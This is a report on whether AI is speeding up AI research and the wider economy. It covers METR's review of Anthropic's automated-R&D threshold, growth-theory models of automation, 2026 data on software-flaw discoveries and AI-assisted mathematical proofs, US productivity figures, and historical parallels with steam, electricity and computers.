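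METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference between an acceleration slightly below twofold and one slightly above it matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold, which Cotra summarises as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, but Cotra thinks it already has.

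Anthropic could benefit from reporting either fast or slow progress. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors think its models are improving quickly, and Anthropic published its figures on code days after filing to go public. But a high figure can trigger the company's own safety commitments and strengthen calls for regulation. METR's involvement reduces the problem of a company grading itself, but Anthropic still controlled which evidence the public could see.

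Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, responded on the day of the report. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to determine exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up as well, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

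### From faster progress to a self-sustaining loop

Even if AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, the feedback loop may still be too weak to sustain itself. Companies keep adding people and chips, which can hold progress at a higher rate, or even raise it, without a self-sustaining loop.

AI's contribution can be growing even when the AECI line is straight. By Cotra's reasoning, improvements get harder to find, so AI has to help more each month to keep the line straight. If its help stopped increasing, progress would gradually slow toward the old pace. METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

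The staff polls allow a rough check of Cunningham and colleagues' condition for a self-sustaining loop. With *r* equal to 1, the condition is met if research effort doubles for each gain of about 4.5 index points. Anthropic employees reported a 12-fold gain in October, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that doubling took four months, the AECI rose by about ten points in that time at METR's recent rate. Assuming that AECI and ECI points are equal and that labour is the whole of research effort, the loop's strength is about 0.47, below the threshold of 1. If labour makes up only a third of research effort, the strength is about 0.16.

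The productivity gain from AI would have to double about every eight weeks to reach the threshold at that pace of progress. A small error in the polls could therefore change the answer. If the gain really doubled in two months instead of four, and labour were the whole of research effort, the loop's strength would be about 0.93. Repeatedly measuring research output at fixed levels of staff and compute would settle this far better than asking employees how productive they feel.

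## Growth theory: how far automation can raise the growth rate

Faster AI research raises living standards only through its effects on the rest of the economy, where people build houses, drive lorries and look after patients. Some economists expect AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point to yearly growth, while others take seriously the possibility of growth at 30% a year. They often start from nearly the same equations but disagree mostly about how much of the work AI will do, how soon, and how much the economy depends on the work that is left.

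### Automation one task at a time

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) treat production as a long list of tasks. People can do all of them, but machines can do only the automated ones. In this framework, AI continues a process that began with the spinning jenny and the steam engine.

In an earlier model by the economist Joseph Zeira, output per worker grows in the long run at the rate *g*/(1 − *α*), where *g* is the growth rate of technology and *α* is the share of tasks that machines do. If technology improves by 1% a year and machines go from doing a third of tasks to doing two thirds, growth rises from 1.5% to 3%. Machines took over many tasks during the twentieth century, but US growth stayed roughly constant.

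Aghion and colleagues account for this by assuming that tasks are poor substitutes for each other. Let *β* be the share of tasks that machines do, *K* the amount of capital and *L* the number of workers. Leaving general technology aside, output is

*Y* = [*β*(*K*/*β*)^*ρ* + (1 − *β*)(*L*/(1 − *β*))^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is below 1, which means that when machines make something cheap, people buy more of it, but its share of spending still falls. This happened with food. A growing share of spending then goes to whatever is hard to improve, an effect the economist William Baumol called "cost disease." Economists call the hard-to-improve tasks "weak links."

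In this model, steady automation produces steady growth. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year and *σ* is 0.5, output per worker eventually grows by about 2% a year, close to the American average since 1870. In Aghion and colleagues' example, workers still earn around two thirds of all income even as their share of the tasks shrinks toward zero.

The growth rate therefore depends on how fast the human share of tasks shrinks. For the economy to grow 30% a year, machines would have to take over about 12% of the remaining human tasks every year, which would leave people with 27% of their original tasks after a decade. Investment would also have to rise enough to supply the machines.

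### The ceiling set by the remaining tasks

Suppose AI does half of all tasks in unlimited quantities and at no cost. With *σ* at 0.5, total output is the harmonic mean of the outputs of the individual tasks. If every task starts with an output of 1, total output is 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/1) = 1. When output at half of the tasks becomes infinite, their term falls to zero, and total output is 1/(0.5/1) = 2. If AI does 90% of tasks instead, total output is 1/(0.1/1) = 10.

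So if the people whose work AI took over don't move to the remaining tasks, output can rise to at most twice its original level in the first case and ten times in the second. If they all move, each remaining task gets twice as many workers in the first case and ten times as many in the second, and the ceilings rise to four and 100 times the original level. The next table shows the ceilings for two elasticities.

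| Share of tasks AI does for free | *σ* = 0.5, workers stay put | *σ* = 0.5, workers move | *σ* = 0.2, workers stay put | *σ* = 0.2, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 3.2 | 316 |

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Chris Tonetti estimate that an infinite supply of software would make the country only about 2% richer.

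A ceiling limits how rich automation can make an economy, but growth could still be very fast before the economy reaches it. If AI took over most tasks within a decade or two, growth could be explosive, meaning about ten times the recent rate or roughly 30% a year, and then slow down. At 30% a year, an economy grows tenfold in about nine years and 100-fold in about 18.

### When no human task is left

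If machines can do every task, the term for human labour drops out of the equation and output becomes proportional to capital. Coefficient Giving gives the resulting growth rate in a technical note:

growth rate = *sq* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of output that people invest, *q* is the yearly output of one unit of machine capital, and *δ* is the yearly depreciation rate. If a dollar of machinery produces 50 cents of output a year, people invest a quarter of output, and machines lose 5% of their value a year, then growth is 7.5% a year. For 30% growth at the same rates of investment and depreciation, a dollar of machinery would have to produce $1.40 a year. Full automation removes the ceiling, but growth is explosive only if machines are cheap relative to what they produce.

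In practice, an economy could take a long time to reach full automation. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), AI learns each task from data that the economy generates as it works. People keep doing some tasks that generate little useful data, because machines remain too inefficient at them to be worth using. With a fixed amount of capital, the human share of tasks keeps falling, but ever more slowly. When people can also invest in more capital, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Whether a model has such a date depends on the difference between 99% and 100% automation, but that difference would matter little to anyone alive during the transition, since the 100-fold ceiling at 99% is already very high.

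### Could AI replace workers?

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) and *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) review the arguments for explosive growth. These arguments depend on AI that can do most or all human work. Such AI would be a kind of capital, so people could invest in more of it, and it could also produce new ideas.

People may not want AI to do all of the work. *The End of Work*, from the American Enterprise Institute, argues that people in richer societies spend more on live music, personal trainers and human carers, and that they are paying partly for the human presence. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that such objections underestimate AI that can flexibly replace people across a wide range of tasks. That is a good reply for accounting or surgery, where customers mostly want the result, but a weaker one for concerts, where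 even a more capable machine can't provide a human performer.

But a preference for human service limits the final size of the economy more than it limits growth on the way there. If 10% of tasks had to stay human, the table's ceiling on output at *σ* = 0.5 would still be between 10 and 100 times today's level. The objection is much stronger if services provided by people account for half the economy, or if people are even less willing to accept substitutes.

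### Building workers like machines

Companies could add AI workers much faster than the human population grows. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap those workers would have to be for this alone to cause explosive growth, with no improvement in technology. They assume that 70% of output depends on labour, that an AI worker is as productive as the average American worker, and that investment can add to both AI workers and ordinary capital. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

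cost of an AI worker ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

where *s* is again the share of output that people invest. At 20%, the limit is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at almost exactly that cost by assuming that AI can match the brain's efficiency, that the brain performs 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and that hardware costs what it did in 2023.

If each AI worker cost ten times as much, growth would fall to about 6% a year, before depreciation. If each cost a tenth as much, growth would be about five times as fast. The estimate of the brain's computing power is uncertain by at least a factor of ten, so the calculation shows that explosive growth is possible, but not that it is likely. The calculation also leaves out the cost of training the AI. Erdil and Besiroglu find that a delay of a few years between investing and getting results would reduce growth only slightly.

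AI workers also need land, energy and materials, which could limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu say that people who raise this objection seldom calculate how much growth those limits would allow. In their model with technological progress, output is *AK*^*β*, where *K* now includes AI workers and *β* (no longer the share of automated tasks) is below 1 if some inputs are fixed. Growth still accelerates if *β* is above 0.68, so resources in fixed supply could account for almost a third of output without preventing explosive growth.

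However, that result assumes that capital can replace resources fairly easily. If the elasticity between them were 0.5, as in the table above, resources would take a growing share of spending as capital accumulated and would eventually limit growth. The amount of growth possible before then depends on how much more energy and material people could obtain, which the formula doesn't show.

Governments could also restrict AI or the building of data centres. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that this would generally require lasting cooperation between countries and control over many separate developers. Any country that opted out would have a lot to gain, and the falling cost of training would make the rules harder to enforce. But rules for particular industries wouldn't need global agreement. A country that required a human doctor, teacher or judge would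 keep those tasks as weak links in its own economy.

Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, adds that businesses take time to change how they work. Telephone companies, for example, took nearly a century to replace hand-operated switchboards with automatic machines. He argues that explosive growth would require frictionless adoption. This overstates the case, because Erdil and Besiroglu's result still holds with delays of a few years, though it might not hold with delays of several decades.

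### Adding new ideas

If AI workers also do research, investment improves technology as well as adding machines. Bloom and colleagues' data on the difficulty of finding ideas imply that doubling research investment eventually makes the US economy about 25% more productive (a factor of 2^0.32). If doubling the machines and AI workers also doubles output directly, doubling them and research investment together raises output about 2.5-fold. The extra output pays for more machines and research, so growth speeds up.

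The exponent of 0.32 is a whole-economy version of *r*, the returns to research effort in models of AI self-improvement. It is well below 1, so automated research alone would run into diminishing returns. Growth accelerates only when machines can also build more machines. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in the latest version of their review. In the models they survey, fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating only research might not.

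Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, find that a growth explosion requires very specific and perhaps unlikely parameter values. They leave artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) out of their model and treat AI as a tool for human researchers. Their result is therefore not strong evidence against Erdil and Besiroglu, who consider what happens if AI replaces researchers.

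Almeida and colleagues also review evidence that the 0.32 figure may be too low. Klüppel and Knott measured research productivity more directly and found no sign that useful ideas were running out. Total research productivity had still fallen, and they suspected that firms were managing research poorly. If they are right, better organisation could reverse part of the decline, and AI systems doing research might face weaker diminishing returns than human researchers seem to have faced.

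Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about 50%, but caution against much confidence in that figure. Trammell and Korinek give no estimate of their own. They cite the 50% as the chance of explosive growth if someone develops artificial general intelligence this century, which is a weaker claim because it leaves out the chance that nobody does. In an earlier report, Davidson gave a tentative 30%, also conditional on sufficiently advanced AI arriving.

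Economists have never observed growth anywhere near this fast in a leading economy. Matt Clancy, whom Rinehart quotes, points out that ten years of growth at 20% would equal about 90 years at the usual 2%. At that speed, simplifying assumptions that are harmless under normal growth might be badly wrong.

### The case for a small effect

Under Hulten's theorem, an economy's productivity gain from a small change is roughly the share of its work affected times the average cost saving on that work. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used this result in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first circulated in 2024) to estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

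According to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026), AI could help with tasks that account for 18% to 19% of wages, but using it would be worthwhile for only about a quarter of them. That leaves less than 5% of the work, so a total gain of 0.66% over a decade implies an average saving of about 14% on those tasks. Doubling both the share of work and the saving would raise the total gain to 2.6%, which is still small for a decade.

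The savings came from experiments in 2022 and 2023, in which AI made people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast. *AI Economics* instead uses records of conversations with Claude from late 2025, which suggest that people did tasks 9 to 12 times as fast. The result is a gain of 1.8 percentage points a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after adjustments. These estimates are probably too high, because people use Claude most where it helps most and a conversation rarely produces a finished piece of work.

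Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, gives Acemoglu's estimate as roughly 0.55% over the next decade. Acemoglu has not raised it as models have improved. According to the notes for the podcast episode *Will AI transform economic growth?*, Anton Korinek considers the estimate a reasonable description of the AI that existed in 2024.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Charles Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth. But he expects weak links, the tasks that hold back output even as others improve, to delay the large gains. For example, a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. The journal's managing editor, who writes the blog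 Conversable Economist, concludes from Jones's arguments that the effect on growth will probably be modest for a decade or two.

In one of Jones's illustrations, AI does all cognitive work, which accounts for half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. That matches the table's entry for *σ* = 0.2 when displaced workers do not move to physical work. If *σ* were 0.5 instead, output would double. If *σ* were 0.2 but all displaced workers could move to physical work, output would rise 2.4-fold. The 19% figure therefore depends as much on the assumptions about substitution and workers as on what AI can do.

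### Would economic data give a warning?

In 2021, Nordhaus, who had compiled the long record of computing costs, looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic data. In his model, as Trammell and Korinek describe it, computers and other capital become such good substitutes for labour that *σ* rises above 1. Investment alone can then keep the economy growing, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital. Nordhaus therefore checked, among other things, whether productivity growth was speeding up and capital's share of income was rising, and concluded that a singularity was not near.

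His data predate today's AI models, so the tests need repeating. They could also miss a coming explosion. In Aghion and colleagues' example, capital's share of income stays near a third even when machines do almost everything. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, an explosion can happen without *σ* first rising above 1. Measuring the share of tasks that machines actually do would probably give an earlier warning than measuring how income is divided.

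### Which research fields would speed up most?

The economist Benjamin Jones, one of Aghion's co-authors, applies the same reasoning to individual research fields. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines to maximize progress. The speedup from AI depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them for its cost, and how much the remaining tasks slow the work.

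With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, his main result simplifies to

speedup = 1/(*γ*/√*C* + 1 − *γ*)²

where *γ* is the share of tasks AI does and *C* is how many times as much AI achieves per dollar as a person on those tasks. The comparison is with research done entirely by people.

| Share of research tasks AI does | AI achieves 10 times as much per dollar | 100 times as much | AI is free |
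|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 28 | 100 |

Making AI ten times better has almost no effect on the speed of research when AI does a tenth of the tasks, but makes research about four times as fast when it does 90% of them. Improving AI at tasks it already does brings diminishing returns, because those tasks take up a shrinking share of the budget. When AI does half the tasks and achieves 100 times as much per dollar as people, improving it by a further 10% speeds up research by less than 1%.

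A field in which most of the work is writing and running code could therefore speed up far more than cancer research. To develop a cancer drug, researchers may identify a mutation and work out a protein's structure, but they must also test compounds in cells, animals and people. AI could make the first steps almost free without greatly shortening the trials. These speedups are also only the immediate effect, before the remaining problems in a field get harder.

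### Similar equations, different numbers

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, uses one model to cover both small and large estimates of AI's effect. Every scenario uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, and the effect depends mainly on how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it for those tasks, and how much it saves each time.

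| Scenario | Effect on GDP in 2030 | Comparable earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Slightly above Acemoglu's estimate |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Forecasts by banks and consultants in 2023 |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Studies of growth with human-level AI |

In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks, people use it for 40% of the work on those tasks, and it reduces the cost of that work by about 36%. AI therefore does 12% of the work humans do in the economy, compared with less than 5% over a decade in Acemoglu's calculation. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP is growing by 15% a year. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, so physical work remains a bottleneck.

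Korinek and colleagues' model and Erdil and Besiroglu's use almost the same number for the difficulty of finding ideas, 0.35 and 0.32, and both take it from Bloom and colleagues. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, faster research adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, because discoveries take time to build up and people still do the physical work. They call this probably a lower bound, since they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. Erdil and Besiroglu get explosive growth because they let investment replace human labour everywhere and place no limit on the time it takes.

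Forecasts also differ because of disagreement about when automation will happen. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fit a weak-link model to past US growth. In one of its results, quoted in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), output is just 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion is perhaps detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, where machines improve at every task as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, mainly because its author expects earlier automation.

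The elasticity between tasks is the least certain of these numbers. Korinek and colleagues trace their value of 0.5 to an estimate based on three broad groups of occupations, and Jones and Tonetti assume a lower value. Other published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. With an elasticity of 0.2, free AI for half of all tasks could add as little as 19% to output, while an elasticity above 1 would remove the ceiling on output gains.

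## Science and the economy so far, compared with earlier technologies

Forecasts of growth depend on how much work AI will do and how soon, and evidence on both is starting to come from outside the AI companies. In 2026, people found software flaws much faster than the year before, and AI models produced proofs that solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. US productivity has grown faster this decade than last, but the improvement began before most firms used AI. Steam, electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, so a small effect from AI this early is weak evidence of how large it will eventually be.

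### Where discovery has sped up

In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms and looked for a change of slope around January 2026. They counted every advance in public knowledge, whether people or AI made it, so they didn't have to decide how much credit AI deserved. However, a change of slope could have causes other than AI. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and although Cunningham and Rush audited the results, they warn that mistakes probably remain.

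The clearest acceleration was in reports of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. The table covers two widely used open-source tools (cURL, which transfers data, and OpenSSL, which encrypts connections), the Firefox browser and Microsoft's products. The fourth column scales the 2026 count up to a full year.

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Yearly rate relative to 2025 | 2026 flaws credited to AI |
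|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 times | 18, possibly 27 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

AI is credited with finding only 1.3% of Microsoft's flaws, far too few to explain the increase. But many finders may not mention that they used AI. Fear of AI-assisted attacks may also have led companies to spend more on older search methods. Microsoft told customers in July to expect more fixes because AI was helping defenders find more flaws.

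Severe flaws also increased, though by less than minor ones in most of METR's data. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities published by notable organisations in June, more than three times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Attacks have grown much more slowly. The security firm VulnCheck found that the number of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited rose by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number reported rose by 45%. Attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw, so that gap may close.

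The discovery of flaws could also slow again, because old code contains a limited number of them. If a program has 100 hidden flaws and a better tool finds half of those remaining each year, it finds 50 in the first year, 25 in the second and about 12 in the third. Programmers keep adding flaws with new code, but part of the 2026 surge probably comes from a backlog that people can clear only once.

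In mathematics, METR's evidence up to August was weaker. Authors posted 743 combinatorics papers to the main preprint site in July, compared with 377 in January and a monthly average of 368 in 2025. The number of papers is a poor measure of their value, so Cunningham and Rush also examined lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up before AI could solve them. AI had helped resolve three entries in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, from Stephen Smale's 1998 list, and the other two (one of them half of a two-part problem) came from a list of 100 problems by Ben Green.

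Mathematicians resolved 13 of Green's problems between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. Between January and mid-August 2026 they resolved three more in whole or part, including one that METR doesn't attribute to AI. At the earlier rate, the chance of resolving three or more in that time would be about one in nine. A longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős shows a clearer rise in solutions in 2026, but its solution dates are unreliable, and it also shows an unexplained rise in 2024.

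Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in any of their seven series on algorithms.

| Series | Recent progress | Recorded contribution of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model (nanoGPT) | About 700-fold less training time since 2019, with regular gains since September 2025 | Five improvements, a small share of the total |
| Training an image classifier (CIFAR-10) | Latest record cut the time by about 23% | Set the latest record |
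| Stockfish chess engine | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One minor speed improvement |
| Gurobi optimisation software | 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in 2022–2025 | None stated |
| MIPLIB, a library of optimisation problems | Largest waves of improvement in 2019 and 2020 | None stated |
| Compressing a sample of Wikipedia (Hutter Prize) | No new record since October 2023 | None |
| Theoretical limit on the cost of multiplying matrices | Exponent fell from 2.3737 to 2.3713 after 2010 | None |

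They find this somewhat puzzling. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported beating the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. If that were typical, records should be falling everywhere. People may be spending far more on AI searches for security flaws than on those for better chess engines. It may also be harder to optimise an algorithm that experts have worked on for decades than to find a bug nobody has looked for.

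Secrecy could explain part of the gap, since AI companies have strong reasons not to publish their best algorithms. METR's later finding of faster progress inside Anthropic fits this explanation. But improving one component can also have little effect on the whole system. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important piece of code in its Gemini models 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

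### Proofs that nobody has read

Between September and November 2026, AI companies and mathematicians using their models announced results on several problems much more famous than those in METR's count. Three of these problems are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

| Result | Announcement | Checking so far |
|---|---|---|
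| Equations for fluid flow (Navier–Stokes) can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid | OpenAI, 8 September | Computer-checked code is public, but it doesn't match the written proof |
| The Kakeya conjecture, about rotating a needle in a small space, holds in every dimension | OpenAI, 26 October | OpenAI released the model's output for experts to study |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how fast an algorithm can be, is false | OpenAI, 26 October | OpenAI released the model's output for experts to study |
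| Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound | OpenAI, 26 October | A committee convened by OpenAI accepted it on 10 November |
| The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, is true | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, 20 November | Outside specialists certified the computer-checked proof on 21 November |
| The fluid equations can break down with no outside force | Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, 20 November | Nobody can check it fully until they release a missing data file |

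Most of the checking relies on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Lean can verify only the exact statement in the code, so people still must check that the statement matches the intended problem.

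The Riemann proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, with no unproven assumptions added. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. A mistake is now very unlikely, although nobody has read the whole proof and Alpöge himself doesn't yet understand all of it.

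OpenAI released a paper and Lean code for the earlier Navier–Stokes result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. The Clay institute said in September that the question had "apparently been settled". According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the institute will consider a prize only after a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it.

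It is also unclear how much of the Navier–Stokes result AI found by itself. OpenAI had about 10,000 agents work on it. Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been working on related equations with Alpöge and AI, told Scientific American that OpenAI turned its attention to outside forces after hearing about their work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before the pair released it. If Buckmaster is right, people made an important choice about which direction to pursue, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were worst at making such choices.

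The physicist Edward Witten, who helped to write the official Yang–Mills problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that the new proof builds on a programme Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. He describes the programme as very complicated but without obvious obstacles, and believes ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. On his account, AI supplied a great deal of skilled labour to an approach someone had already found. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, has no such approach, and Witten guesses that its solution is "pretty far off".

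He also doubts the proof will change how physicists work, because they already trusted the theory. The Riemann proof will be more useful to mathematicians, since many published theorems assume the hypothesis is true. But neither result makes anything cheaper to produce. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI, because a program can check the answer. METR has no comparable series for biology or chemistry, where scientists mostly judge work by its quality, which no single number captures.

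### Productivity before and after the AI boom

US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 3.6% in the headline is one quarter's growth expressed as a yearly rate. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Over nearly seven years, that difference would mean an hour of work now produces about 5% more than it would have at the old rate.

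The timing fits AI poorly as an explanation, because the faster productivity growth started three years before the release of ChatGPT. Growth then slowed from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), even though AI models improved greatly and more firms started to use them. Growth might still have slowed more without AI.

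A single quarter's figure is almost useless for detecting a change in growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4%, and the bureau raised it to 2.1% three months later. Yearly figures vary less, but if growth normally moves up and down by about one percentage point from year to year, a lasting rise of one point would still take roughly four years to stand out clearly from chance.

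Labour's share of US output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A falling share is one of the signs Nordhaus looked for, but the US share has been falling since about 2000, long before today's AI.

Growing AI investment makes output figures harder to interpret, because building data centres adds to measured output whether or not they later prove useful. Government statisticians count a new data centre as investment in the quarter when the work is done. They subtract imported equipment, as NDTV Profit's *US GDP Grows 4.3% In Third Quarter, Fastest In Two Years* (2025) notes, so an imported chip initially adds nothing to domestic output. American work on the project, such as construction and engineering, counts in full.

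This spending can also raise labour productivity, even before any firm uses AI. Suppose people in an economy work 100 billion hours a year and produce $100 of output an hour, or $10 trillion. If half a billion of those hours move into building data centres, where an hour of work produces $200 of output, total output rises to $10.05 trillion. Productivity rises by 0.5% because total hours haven't changed. This gain stops growing once investment levels off, and it reverses if investment falls.

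Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated in 2025 that investment in computing equipment and software, which was about 4% of US output, accounted for 92% of the growth in output in the first half of that year. He didn't subtract imports, so the true contribution was smaller. Growth elsewhere in the economy was also unusually weak in that period. The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026) says that AI spending probably fuelled the strong productivity figures later in 2025, but that hiring may also have been weak because tighter trade and immigration policies had reduced both the demand for workers and their supply.

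Data on individual industries and firms are more informative than the national totals. Goldman Sachs found in 2025 that the pickup in productivity was concentrated in technology and related fields such as engineering and consulting, according to Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival*. Those fields use AI heavily, but Goldman thought it was too early to attribute the whole pickup to AI.

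The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau surveys discussed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of large companies were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of all companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Competing firms may pass savings on to customers, so productivity could rise even if profits don't. Still, most companies did not report an effect on profit, even though a very small saving would count.

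Early statistics can also understate a new technology's value. A firm that adopts AI may spend months retraining staff and redesigning its work. Statisticians count those hours as labour but don't count the redesign as a new asset, so productivity appears to fall. Later the firm benefits from the redesign, and productivity appears to rise faster than it really does. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. The data-centre boom has the opposite effect on the figures, and nobody knows which effect is currently larger.

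### A century of waiting for steam

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts measured steam power's contribution to British productivity growth. He added the gains from giving workers more steam-powered equipment to the gains from better engines. Steam contributed almost nothing before 1830, even though James Watt's engine had gone on sale half a century earlier. Its largest contribution, about 0.4 percentage points a year, came between 1850 and 1870. In 1800, British water wheels supplied about three times as much power as steam engines, which used so much coal that many mill owners had no reason to switch. High-pressure engines later cut the cost of steam power and made it practical for railways and ships.

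Electricity arrived faster but still took about forty years. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) explains the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts connected the shaft to every machine. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine. Factories had several storeys to keep the shafts short, and the whole system had to turn even if only one machine was running.

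The first factory owners to try electricity mostly replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. That saved some fuel and little else. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them in cheap single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required a new factory, and an owner whose old factory still worked had little reason to abandon it.

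Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in 1882. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share reached about half only around 1920. Over the next decade, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster than before, and the economist Paul David attributes roughly half of that increase to the spread of electric motors.

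Computers had a similar history. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, then by nearly 3% a year until 2004. Computing accounted for most of the increase in the late 1990s. After 2004, growth fell back to around 1.5%.

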